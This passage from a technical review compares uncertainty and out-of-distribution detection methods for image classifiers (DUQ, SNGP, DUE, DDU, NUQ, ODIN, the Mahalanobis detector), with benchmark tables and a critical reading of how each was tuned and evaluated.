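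On Fashion-MNIST, DUQ beat the single softmax network by 11.2 points, but the penalty accounts for only 0.7. The other 10.5 come from replacing the softmax with centroids and their associated loss. The standard deviation over five runs was 0.4 points without the penalty and 0.7 with it, so a gain of 0.7 could easily be chance.

Choosing λ was harder than choosing σ. For σ, van Amersfoort and colleagues took the value with the best validation accuracy when λ was zero. Accuracy can't select λ, because a stronger penalty tends to lower it. Tuning on MNIST itself would have given DUQ an unfair advantage. They therefore tuned λ on notMNIST, the set of letters in various typefaces, and then tested on MNIST:

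| λ | Accuracy (%) | AUROC on notMNIST (%) | AUROC on MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 94.8 |
| 0.05 | 92.4 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| 0.1 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 94.8 |
| 0.2 | 92.2 | 94.5 | 94.4 |
| 0.3 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| 0.5 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 93.2 |
| 1.0 | 91.9 | 94.5 | 93.4 |

They take it as support for the procedure that λ = 0.05 gave the best result on both OOD sets. But λ = 0.5 did equally well on notMNIST, and on MNIST it scored 93.2%, lower than DUQ without any penalty, as did every other value from 0.2 upwards. The notMNIST results for five of the seven values lie within 0.2 points of one another, while the standard deviation at λ = 0.05 is 1.8, so the notMNIST results were little help in choosing λ.

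In a test closer to practical use, Van Amersfoort and colleagues mixed the clothing and digit test sets, rejected the images with the lowest scores, and measured accuracy on the rest. They counted every prediction for a digit as an error. DUQ did better than the five-network ensemble, even though the ensemble classified 93.6% of clothing images correctly and DUQ only 92.4%.

### Photographs against house numbers

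The penalty made a much larger difference on CIFAR-10. Without it, DUQ reached an AUROC of 86.1%, 4.5 points below the ordinary softmax network. With the penalty at λ = 0.5, DUQ reached 92.7%, ahead of the softmax network and slightly behind the ensemble of five. This gain of 6.6 points is large compared with the standard deviation between runs, which fell from 3.2 points to 1.3 with the penalty.

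Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that collapse explains the difference between the two datasets. CIFAR-10 classes are varied, so pulling all their images to one centroid may require the network to discard more information. This is plausible, but the experiment measured only detection, not whether the features had become more sensitive. The two-sided penalty also limits steep gradients, and the smoother function could account for some or all of the gain. A run with the one-sided penalty on the same images would have helped separate the two explanations.

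The scores for the two datasets still overlapped. Most CIFAR-10 test images had kernel values close to 1, while the values for the SVHN house numbers were spread fairly evenly over the range. If they were exactly even, about a tenth of the house numbers would score above 0.9. SVHN is the only OOD set in this experiment, and house numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so the result gives no evidence about near-OOD inputs.

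For this dataset, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose λ without any OOD images. They used the kernel score to separate correctly classified validation images from misclassified ones, and selected λ by the AUROC on that task. They report that values chosen this way also detected OOD inputs well. An operator can run this test even when no suitable outlier set exists, as with a disease that has never appeared in a scan. But misclassified validation images are often ambiguous, and a setting that gives low scores to ambiguous images may not give low scores to unfamiliar ones. The paper gives OOD results for only two values of λ on CIFAR-10, 0 and 0.5, so it is unclear how closely AUROC on the validation task tracks OOD detection.

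The penalty lowered classification accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%, or about 17% more errors. It also made training take nearly four times as long. One pass through the training data took 103 seconds with the penalty and 27 without, mainly because of the extra backward pass. A softmax network took 21 seconds per pass, so training an ensemble of five (105 seconds) takes about as long as training one DUQ network with the penalty. When making predictions, DUQ takes only 25% longer than a single softmax network and is about four times faster than the ensemble. The ensemble was more accurate, at 95.2%, and had a slightly higher AUROC. Larger ensembles raised the AUROC only a little more, to 94.2% with 15 networks.

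DUQ did less well in a recent comparison by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), who trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 as part of *probly*, a software package with a benchmark of uncertainty methods. DUQ's AUROC was 85.7% on near-OOD inputs and 90.2% on far-OOD inputs, compared with 87.2% and 91.2% for an ordinary classifier. Only the near-OOD difference exceeds the variation between runs. These results suggest that DUQ's advantage over a softmax network on house numbers doesn't extend to OOD inputs in general, but they don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

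DUQ has also run into problems with larger datasets and networks. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) left it out of their ImageNet tests in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* because of memory and stability problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to train properly with a larger network, probably because of the gradient penalty.

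## Spectral normalisation and feature density in place of the gradient penalty

DUQ worked with a ResNet-18 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. When Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, tried to train it with the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they could not get a model of reasonable quality. They suspected the gradient penalty and replaced it with spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch distances. They began by fitting DUQ's output layer to a feature extractor that they had already trained. After careful tuning, they managed to train the whole network together. AUROC in per cent:

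| Training data | OOD inputs | Softmax score | Ensemble of five | DUQ on pretrained features | DUQ, all layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.7 | 82.9 | 83.6 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 81.5 | 86.5 | 87.2 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed noise | 76.6 | 83.7 | 83.8 | 91.1 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 80.4 | 84.4 | 57.4 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 28.2 | 51.9 | 67.3 | 71.4 |

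ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet's classes, and ImageNet-O contains images of other classes. (The paper swaps the two names when it discusses the results.) DUQ beat the ensemble on all three CIFAR-100 tests, but its AUROC had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points over three runs, larger than most of its lead. On ImageNet-R, DUQ did worse than the softmax score.

It is uncertain whether the penalty caused the failure, because Kotelevskii and colleagues changed the tuning as well as the regulariser. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues also failed to train DUQ on CIFAR-100. They blamed the centroids, which become very noisy with 100 classes and few images of each. In a batch of 128 images, each class would have only one or two to update its centroid. But Kotelevskii and colleagues kept the centroids and still trained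 successfully, so noisy centroids alone don't make training impossible.

### Limits on stretching and shrinking

Spectral normalisation limits how much a weight matrix W can stretch a vector. The largest stretch factor is W's largest singular value, s. If s exceeds a chosen bound c, the method multiplies W by c/s. It estimates s by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and then by the transpose of W, rescaling it each time, so that the vector turns towards the direction W stretches most. Kotelevskii and colleagues used three iterations. This takes much less computation than the gradient penalty's extra backward pass.

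Spectral normalisation alone sets only an upper limit, c, on how much a layer's matrix can stretch differences between inputs. If a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.5, normalising it with c = 0.9 changes these factors to 0.9 and 0.15, so differences in the second direction shrink even more than before.

The lower limit comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A residual block computes f(x) = x + g(x), where g is the branch that contains the weights. If g has a Lipschitz constant a, then two inputs at distance d leave the branch at most a·d apart. The difference between the block's outputs is the original difference plus the difference from the branch. By the triangle inequality, its length lies between

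(1 − a) · d and (1 + a) · d

With a = 0.9, distances change by a factor between 0.1 and 1.9. A function that keeps this factor between a lower limit above zero and a finite upper limit is called bi-Lipschitz. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' two-feature example, (1, 0) and (1, 1000) lie 1,000 apart, so they are still at least 100 apart after one such block. These limits apply to every direction and every pair of inputs, whereas DUQ's penalty controls one direction at each training point.

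The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. Ten blocks with a = 0.9 could shrink a distance by a factor of 10 billion or stretch it 613 times. With a = 0.1, ten blocks could shrink a distance to no less than 0.35 times its original size and stretch it to no more than 2.6 times, but each block can then do little more than copy its input.

Ordinary image networks also contain layers that break the assumption:

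- In the original ResNet design, a ReLU follows the addition and sets all negative values to zero, so two inputs that differ only in those values become identical.
- Batch normalisation rescales activations by a learned factor, which can push the branch's constant above 1 even when its weights obey the bound.
- Where the image shrinks or the number of channels changes, the shortcut no longer copies its input.
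- Average pooling near the output gives the same result for any two grids of activations with the same mean.

A ResNet-50 turns the 150,528 numbers of a typical ImageNet input into 2,048 features, and any continuous map that does this must give some different inputs the same features. At best, the network distinguishes the images that matter, and only experiments can show whether it does.

The choice of c also matters because the lower limit requires a to stay below 1. If c allows a larger value, a branch can cancel the shortcut completely.

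### Setting the limits for the whole network

*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (Kinoshita and Toyoizumi, 2024) argues that controlling each layer separately gives only a loose bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant. In its experiments, spectrally normalised networks fitted the line y = 50x perfectly only once the permitted Lipschitz constant reached about 100, twice the slope of the line. Residual blocks whose branch has a Lipschitz constant below 1 also can't represent y = −x, because the branch would have to compute −2x, which has a constant of 2.

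Their own network has two parameters, α and β, that set the limits for the complete function. It computes

f(x) = argmax over y of {x · y − F(y)} + αx

where F is a neural network built to be convex, with an added term |y|²/(2β) that guarantees a minimum curvature. The curvature of F controls how far the best y moves when x changes. In one dimension, if F(y) is exactly y²/(2β), the best y is βx and f has slope α + β. More curvature makes y respond less, so the slope falls towards α, but the term αx stops it from going lower. Every distance therefore changes by a factor between α and α + β.

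Each prediction requires an optimisation to find y, and in practice this stops after a finite number of steps. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi prove that the steps converge to a function with the required bounds. They tried the network in DUQ in place of the gradient penalty and report that it can improve on previous methods. The design would be harder to scale to photographs, because the output of f has as many entries as its input and so the network doesn't reduce the size of an image. Like the residual blocks, f cannot represent the function −x, because f is the gradient of a convex function and −x is not.

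### Gaussian-process output layers

A distance-preserving feature extractor is useful only if the output layer responds to distance. A softmax layer does not, since a feature vector far from the training data can still produce a large gap between logits. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) replaced the softmax layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The combination of this output layer and the distance-preserving extractor is called the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, or SNGP.

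SNGP first turns the feature vector z into a longer vector φ, whose entries are cosines:

φ(x) = cos(Wz + b)

Here W and b are random and stay fixed throughout training. The dot product of two such vectors approximates a Gaussian kernel of the distance between the original features. It is large for nearby inputs and close to zero for distant ones. A learned matrix B then gives the mean logits, Bφ(x). The variance, as *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) writes it, is the same for every class:

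v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΨᵀΨ + I)⁻¹ φ(x)

Ψ stacks the φ vectors of the training data, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose φ(x) has a squared length of 100. If 99 training inputs have the same φ vector as x, the variance is 100/9,901, or about 0.01. If φ(x) is perpendicular to the φ vector of every training input, the variance is 100.

To get probabilities, one can draw logits at random and average the results, or use a standard approximation that divides each logit by √(1 + πv/8). With two classes and a gap of 5 between the mean logits, the confidence stays at 0.993 when v is 0.01 but falls to 0.69 when v is 100. The logits are also bounded, because every entry of φ lies between −1 and 1. SNGP therefore avoids the problem that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks, whose confidence can approach 1 far from the training data.

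The 2020 paper reports that SNGP was competitive with a deep ensemble in calibration and OOD detection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while keeping the accuracy and speed of a single network. A later version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), describes the aim as a simple, practical baseline rather than a better approximation to an exact Gaussian process. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) points out that SNGP's variance measures only the uncertainty given one set of features. An ensemble also expresses uncertainty about which features the network should have learned, because each member learns its own.

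*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* introduced a close relative, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE). It uses the same kind of feature extractor but approximates the Gaussian process with inducing points, a set of reference points in feature space that summarise the training data. DUE computes a kernel value between the input's features and each point. With a single inducing point, a prior variance of 1 and a remaining variance r at the point itself, the variance at the input is

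1 − k² (1 − r)

where k is the kernel value. If r is 0.05, an input with k = 0.9 has a variance of 0.23, and one with k = 0.01 has a variance of almost exactly 1. The inducing points resemble DUQ's centroids, but a class can have many of them and its features don't have to gather at one place.

Earlier versions of deep kernel learning, which trains a Gaussian process and its feature extractor together, needed a pretrained extractor. DUE trains from scratch, with no reported overhead over a softmax network. In its paper, DUE beat all the other single-pass methods at telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN. There is less independent evidence for DUE than for SNGP, partly because Postels and colleagues left DUE out of their tests as too similar to SNGP.

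### A density for unfamiliarity, entropy for ambiguity

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues kept the softmax and added a separate detector. Their method, from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), is known as DDU, and it has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation.
2. Pass the training set through it once and fit a Gaussian distribution to the feature vectors of each class.
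3. For a test input, add up the densities of these Gaussians at its feature vector, weighting each by how common the class is. A low total flags the input as OOD.
4. If the density is high, use the entropy of the softmax probabilities to decide whether the input is ambiguous.

This separates two cases that can get the same low score from DUQ. In a network trained on digits, an ambiguous digit should have a high density and a high entropy, while a letter of the alphabet should have a low density, which makes its entropy unreliable. But if the network places ambiguous digits in a gap between two classes, the Gaussians give them a low density too, even if the training data contained many similar digits.

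DDU needs no OOD data for tuning and no changes to the test image, whereas Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector uses both. Mukhoti and colleagues report that DDU performs on par with deep ensembles. However, fitting the Gaussians can be difficult. With the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, the covariance matrix of one class has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and CIFAR-100 provides 500 training images per class to estimate them. Most directions in feature space therefore have no measured variance, and the density there depends on whatever correction the user adds.

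Kotelevskii and colleagues tested DDU and SNGP on the same networks and datasets as DUQ, along with their own method, NUQ. NUQ divides an estimate of label noise near the input by an estimate of the feature density, so its uncertainty rises where training data are sparse. AUROC in per cent:

| Detector | SVHN | LSUN | Smoothed noise | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 86.2 | 83.7 | 60.9 | 85.0 | 75.8 |
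| DDU | 89.6 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 80.1 | 74.1 |
| DDU without spectral normalisation | 88.7 | 91.3 | 95.7 | not given | not given |
| NUQ | 89.7 | 92.3 | 96.8 | 99.5 | 82.4 |
| NUQ without spectral normalisation | 86.8 | 91.2 | 95.5 | not given | not given |

The rows without spectral normalisation show that the feature density accounts for most of the improvement over the softmax score in the CIFAR-100 tests. On SVHN, the softmax score reached 79.7%. Fitting Gaussians to the features of an unregularised network raised this to 88.7%, and spectral normalisation added another 0.9 points. On the other two CIFAR-100 tests, the density added 9.8 and 19.1 points, and spectral normalisation added 0.8 and 1.4. All six comparisons favour spectral normalisation, but most of its gains are within the variation between runs. The density could not have worked so well on the unregularised network's features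 if feature collapse had been severe.

SNGP's results on CIFAR-100 varied widely, with standard deviations of 7 to 13 points, and on smoothed noise it did worse than the softmax score.

NUQ and DDU are nearly tied on CIFAR-100 because NUQ, like DDU, used one Gaussian per class there. On ImageNet, Kotelevskii and colleagues switched NUQ to a density built from the nearest training examples, and it did much better than DDU. They suspect that the features of each ImageNet class are too irregular for a single Gaussian, and a plot of the features is consistent with this. NUQ's 99.5% on ImageNet-R still needs independent confirmation. The paper also gives two different figures for DDU on that test, 80.1% and 74.2%.

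*Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) applies the same combination of spectral normalisation and a Gaussian density to evidential networks, which estimate how much evidence supports each class. It justifies spectral normalisation mainly by the upper limit, which keeps features from changing too much in response to meaningless changes in the input. This rationale differs from preventing collapse and doesn't need the lower limit.

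### Errors under gradual shift

Besides detecting unfamiliar inputs, an uncertainty score can help an operator judge which predictions are still correct when, for example, a camera's images gradually get darker or noisier. Postels and colleagues tested this by corrupting images in 15 ways at five levels of severity and measuring how well each score separated correct predictions from wrong ones. They call this calibration, although it concerns only the order of the scores, not whether predictions with a stated probability of 80% are correct 80% of the time.

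They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also tested semantic segmentation, in which the network labels every pixel, on corrupted street scenes from Cityscapes and on scenes from the CARLA driving simulator with changing daylight and rain. In the table, AUROC is the probability, in per cent, that a correct prediction gets a better score than a wrong one. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout averages several predictions, each made with different activations switched off at random.

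| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
| MC dropout | 86.6 | 81.8 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 85.0 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| SNGP | 83.3 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| DUQ | 77.3 | training failed | training failed | training failed |
| DDU | 67.3 | 63.5 | 73.1 | 46.7 |

DDU did worst on CIFAR and on CARLA. Its 46.7% on CARLA is below chance, so it tended to assign slightly higher certainty to the pixels that the network got wrong. Postels and colleagues attribute this to the density, which does not take the prediction into account. Features contain information unrelated to whether the label is right, such as the colour of the light, and an unusual value still lowers the density.

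They conclude that SNGP is the only single-pass method that consistently beats softmax entropy. Their figures support this on three of the four datasets, but on CARLA SNGP was behind softmax entropy, at 85.3% against 85.4%.

DDU's design suggests an answer to part of the criticism. Mukhoti and colleagues use the density to detect unfamiliar inputs and the softmax entropy to identify likely errors on familiar ones, but the test ranked errors by density alone. A user following the original procedure would discard low-density images and rank the rest by entropy. This defence is weaker for mild corruptions, where a user would want to keep most of the images and still know which predicted labels to trust. Accepting it also means conceding that the density doesn't measure how reliable a prediction is.

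Mucsányi and colleagues provide evidence that dataset size also matters. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the scores became worse at identifying errors as accuracy fell. On ImageNet, the scores from every method except the Mahalanobis detector remained almost as good at identifying errors, even when corruption had cut accuracy to below 25%. The CIFAR results of Postels and colleagues may therefore exaggerate the problem for networks trained on large datasets.

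### Whether the regularisation explains the detection

If these methods work because they preserve distances, stronger regularisation should improve their scores, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with a range of regularisation strengths and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. For DUQ, a stronger gradient penalty correlated with worse identification of errors (−0.83). The correlations for DDU (−0.30) and SNGP (0.58) were weaker. Their direction is hard to interpret because a smaller parameter means stronger regularisation in both methods, and the paper doesn't make clear whether its table accounts for this. Postels and colleagues also report that regularisation strength was weakly linked to OOD detection for the distance-based methods.

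They found a clear link between stronger regularisation and better scores only for MIR, with a rank correlation of 0.96. MIR doesn't try to preserve distances. It trains a decoder to reconstruct the image from the features, which forces the features to retain information about the input. MIR still identified errors less well than softmax entropy on CIFAR-100 and in both segmentation tests.

Their explanation is that spectral normalisation preserves the straight-line distance between lists of pixel values, which is a poor measure of difference between images. Moving a photograph of a striped shirt sideways by the width of a stripe can change nearly every pixel on the shirt, while replacing a small road sign with another changes only a few. Features that preserved these distances would make the shifted shirt appear more unusual than the new road sign.

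The MNIST experiment, however, is a limited test of the theory. Its network was small and fully connected, with three hidden layers. Unless those layers had residual connections, spectral normalisation set no lower limit on distances, and stronger regularisation could even have encouraged collapse. The networks in the CIFAR and segmentation tests did have residual connections, but Postels and colleagues chose each method's regularisation strength by validation loss. That loss measures performance on familiar images and may favour a setting too weak to help with unfamiliar ones.

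The comparison by Kotelevskii and colleagues avoids the first problem because it used a ResNet-50, and it measured OOD detection directly. It found that spectral normalisation helped a little and the feature density helped much more. This fits DUQ's results on Fashion-MNIST, where the centroids gave most of the gain, though on CIFAR-10 the gradient penalty mattered much more.

### Disagreement in recent assessments

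Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, place DDU, DUQ and DUE in the top tier for OOD detection and note that these methods need little computation, though they treat deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty overall. Their ratings are qualitative and summarise results from many papers.

Mucsányi and colleagues got a very different result for DDU when they reimplemented and tested 18 methods on ImageNet, using the same pretrained ResNet-50. The task was to separate clean ImageNet images from moderately corrupted ones, and DDU came last, with an AUROC of 67.5%. The Mahalanobis detector, which also uses Gaussian feature densities, came first, but its developers' procedure trains it on examples of the inputs it is meant to detect, in this case images corrupted at the same severity. Its advantage disappeared at the next level of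 severity.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of OOD inputs. Mucsányi and colleagues tested covariate shift, in which the image changes but its class doesn't, as when a photograph of a dog is blurred. Most of the tests that established DDU's reputation instead used images of different things, such as house numbers. The dataset also matters. When Mucsányi and colleagues repeated their 13 tasks on CIFAR-10, the ranking of methods differed substantially from the ImageNet ranking on nine.

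## Moving the input along its gradient: ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector

DUQ, SNGP and DDU all change how a network trains, so they don't help someone who has a trained classifier and can't retrain it. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) proposed ODIN for that situation. ODIN leaves the network's weights unchanged and slightly alters each test image before scoring it. A year later, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance adopted the same step with a different score.

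### Temperature and a small step

ODIN first divides the logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

pₖ(x; T) = exp(fₖ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

It then computes the input gradient of the log of the top probability, p(x; T), and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises that probability:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p(x; T))

Finally, ODIN runs the network on the altered image x̃ and uses the top probability, at the same temperature, as the detection score. The predicted class still comes from the original image, so ODIN doesn't affect accuracy. Adversarial attacks use the same kind of step in the opposite direction, to lower the network's probability for the correct label.

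Dividing the logits by T never changes which class has the highest probability for an image, but it can change which of two images gets the higher score. Suppose a photograph of a dog has logits of 10 for dog, 7 for cat and −2 for truck, and an unfamiliar image has logits of 8, 4 and 4. At T = 1, the dog scores 0.953 and the unfamiliar image 0.965, which is the wrong order. At T = 1,000, the order is right, with scores of 0.3350 for the dog and 0.3342 for the unfamiliar image.

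Liang and colleagues explain the reversal with a Taylor expansion. At a high temperature, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 7.5 for the dog and 4 for the unfamiliar image. At T = 1, it depends mostly on the gap between the top two logits, so the dog's high cat logit lowers its score, while its low truck logit barely raises it. In their measurements, familiar images tended to have larger average gaps, with the lower logits more spread out.

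The effect of the step follows from a first-order approximation:

log p(x̃; T) ≈ log p(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ₓ log p(x; T)‖₁

The last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Each pixel moves in the direction that raises the score, so every entry adds to it. If two images start with the same score and these sums are 30 and 10, a step of 0.0014 raises their log probabilities by 0.042 and 0.014. The step therefore separates familiar from unfamiliar images only if familiar ones have larger gradients. Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images usually had larger gradients in the networks they tested, even when they compared images with the same starting score, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this.

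The temperature also affects how much an image gains from the step. At T = 1, the gradient of the log probability shrinks towards zero as confidence approaches 1, so the most confident images gain least. At T = 1,000, all the probabilities are close to equal, so this effect disappears.

### ODIN's results and settings

The main experiments used classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These are some of the FPR95 figures for a DenseNet, in per cent:

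| Training data | OOD inputs | Softmax score | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 33.6 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1 | 47.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 82.2 | 44.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 95.4 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 classes | CIFAR-100, other 20 classes | 84.1 | 81.1 |

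ODIN helped a lot when the unfamiliar images came from a visibly different collection, but barely helped when they were new classes from the same collection. In one example, a red pepper from an unseen class produced nearly the same outputs as an apple from a known class.

The gains also depended on the network and the metric. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet from 45.6% to 25.5% but raised AUROC only from 91.0% to 92.1%.

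Raising the temperature to about 100 improved detection, but raising it further had little effect. Salehi and colleagues judge that the temperature generally contributes more than the step. Liang and colleagues' final settings fit this view. They used T = 1,000 for almost every set of photographs, whereas the best ε ranged from 0 to 0.0038. For cropped LSUN scenes, the CIFAR-10 DenseNet did best with no step. A step that is too large makes detection worse, probably because the first-order approximation becomes inaccurate. The useful steps are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.0014 is about a third of one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

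### Distance to the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the softmax score with a distance between feature vectors. Their detector passes the training set through a finished network and computes the mean feature vector μ of each class. It also computes one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how features vary around their class means. The score of a test input with feature vector z is

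M(x) = −min over classes of (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The quantity being minimised is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It measures distance relative to the normal variation in each direction. Suppose there are two features, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them, so that they usually rise and fall together. If an input differs from the class mean by a in the first feature and b in the second, the squared distance is

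(a² + b² − 1.8ab) / 0.19

| Difference from the class mean | Squared Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4.2 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 20 |

The second input is closer to the class by Euclidean distance but much farther away by Mahalanobis distance. Each of its features is only one standard deviation from the mean, but one is high while the other is low, which is rare in the training images.

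A shared matrix is easier to estimate than DDU's separate ones, because all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images can contribute to the estimate. However, using one matrix assumes that every class varies in the same way.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by its connection to the softmax. If the features of each class are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax over linear logits. Expanding the squared distance shows what this form leaves out:

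zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μᵀΣ⁻¹z + μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The Mahalanobis score keeps this term, which is useful for detection because it grows as z moves away from all the classes at once. The connection doesn't prove that the features of a softmax classifier are Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues claim only that they might be. As evidence, they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean and got about the same accuracy as the softmax.

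### The input step and the earlier layers

The full detector has two further parts. One is a step like ODIN's, which moves each pixel by ε in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ M(x))

ODIN's argument for the step doesn't carry over directly to the Mahalanobis detector. The gradient of a squared distance is proportional to the distance, so other things being equal, an input far from every class gains more from the step than a nearby one, whereas the detector needs the nearby input to gain more. The gain also depends on how strongly the features respond to the pixels, and this may outweigh the effect of distance, but Lee and colleagues support the step with experiments rather than analysis.

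The other part combines several layers by taking a weighted sum of their scores. At the end of each block of layers, the detector averages each channel's activations over the image, fits means and a covariance matrix, and takes a separate input step. Earlier layers retain information that the classifier later discards, and their scores were often better than the last layer's.

For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with SVHN house numbers as OOD inputs, the FPR95 was 67.5% with the softmax score and 13.4% with ODIN. Mahalanobis distance on the last features alone gave 45.5%. Adding the input step lowered this to 7.7%, adding the earlier layers instead lowered it to 8.6%, and adding both lowered it to 3.6%. The distance alone did much worse than ODIN, so the detector's lead came from the two additions, each of which has settings to choose.

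### Detecting adversarial examples

Lee and colleagues also used the detector on adversarial examples, which are familiar images with small changes designed to make the classifier fail. They created them with four attacks. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every pixel once in the direction that increases the loss. They trained the layer weights either on the attack in question or on FGSM alone. The results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 are AUROC in per cent:

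| Attack | Weights trained on this attack | Weights trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| BIM (repeated FGSM steps) | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| DeepFool | 91.6 | 78.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 95.8 | 93.9 |

With FGSM training, a score based on distances to nearest neighbours was the strongest rival, reaching 71.9% on DeepFool and 77.5% on Carlini–Wagner. The Mahalanobis detector therefore transfers well to most attacks it hasn't seen. But these attacks were designed to fool the classifier, not the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could also reduce the Mahalanobis distance, using the same gradient step that the detector applies to its inputs.

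### Tuning on the inputs to be detected

A weakness of both ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector is that their settings were chosen using images from the OOD datasets on which they were tested. For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images and used them to pick the best of 210 combinations of temperature and step size. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from the training distribution and 1,000 from each OOD dataset to choose a step size and to train a logistic regression that set the layer weights. The Mahalanobis detector is therefore partly a supervised classifier for the OOD dataset it is tested on.

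Liang and colleagues argue that the choice of tuning images hardly matters. When they tuned ODIN for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet on Gaussian noise, it detected TinyImageNet images as well as when they tuned it on those images. Tuning on cropped LSUN scenes, however, raised the FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet from 7.5% to 14.9%.

Lee and colleagues offered an alternative, which is to tune on training images and FGSM versions of them. An operator can always make these. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, went further and used only familiar images. They fixed the temperature at 1,000, gave all layers equal weight, and chose the step size that most increased the average score of familiar validation images. This relies on Liang and colleagues' finding that familiar images gain more from the step. The table compares the three procedures by FPR95, in per cent, on DenseNets:

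| Training data | OOD inputs | ODIN: OOD images / FGSM / familiar only | Mahalanobis: OOD images / FGSM / familiar only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.8 / 29.5 / 51.3 | 9.2 / 10.4 / 9.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 7.6 / 12.9 / 48.1 | 5.0 / 5.1 / 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 3.8 / 7.1 / 40.8 | 2.8 / 2.8 / 8.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 29.4 / 60.2 / 64.7 | 17.5 / 37.8 / 56.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 57.4 / 56.8 / 40.6 | 13.4 / 12.8 / 18.0 |
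| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 58.8 / 57.9 / 36.0 | 8.6 / 8.6 / 17.4 |

The familiar-only figures come from networks that Hsu and colleagues trained themselves, and the other figures come from Lee and colleagues, so small differences between the two sets mean little. The different sources probably also explain why ODIN did better without OOD tuning in the last two rows.

On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector lost little without OOD images, while ODIN lost most of its advantage. Hsu and colleagues found that ODIN's AUROC was below that of the plain softmax score on five of six sets of photographs. This may be partly because the smallest step size they tried was 0.0025, whereas Liang and colleagues had usually found 0.0014 to be best for this kind of network.

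The Mahalanobis detector did much worse on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 when it was tuned on FGSM examples instead of OOD images, although Lee and colleagues say that it keeps its performance without OOD images. Its FPR95 rose from 9.1% to 43.4% on LSUN and from 8.1% to 58.1% on SVHN. It still beat the softmax score, but its best-known results depended on tuning on the OOD data.

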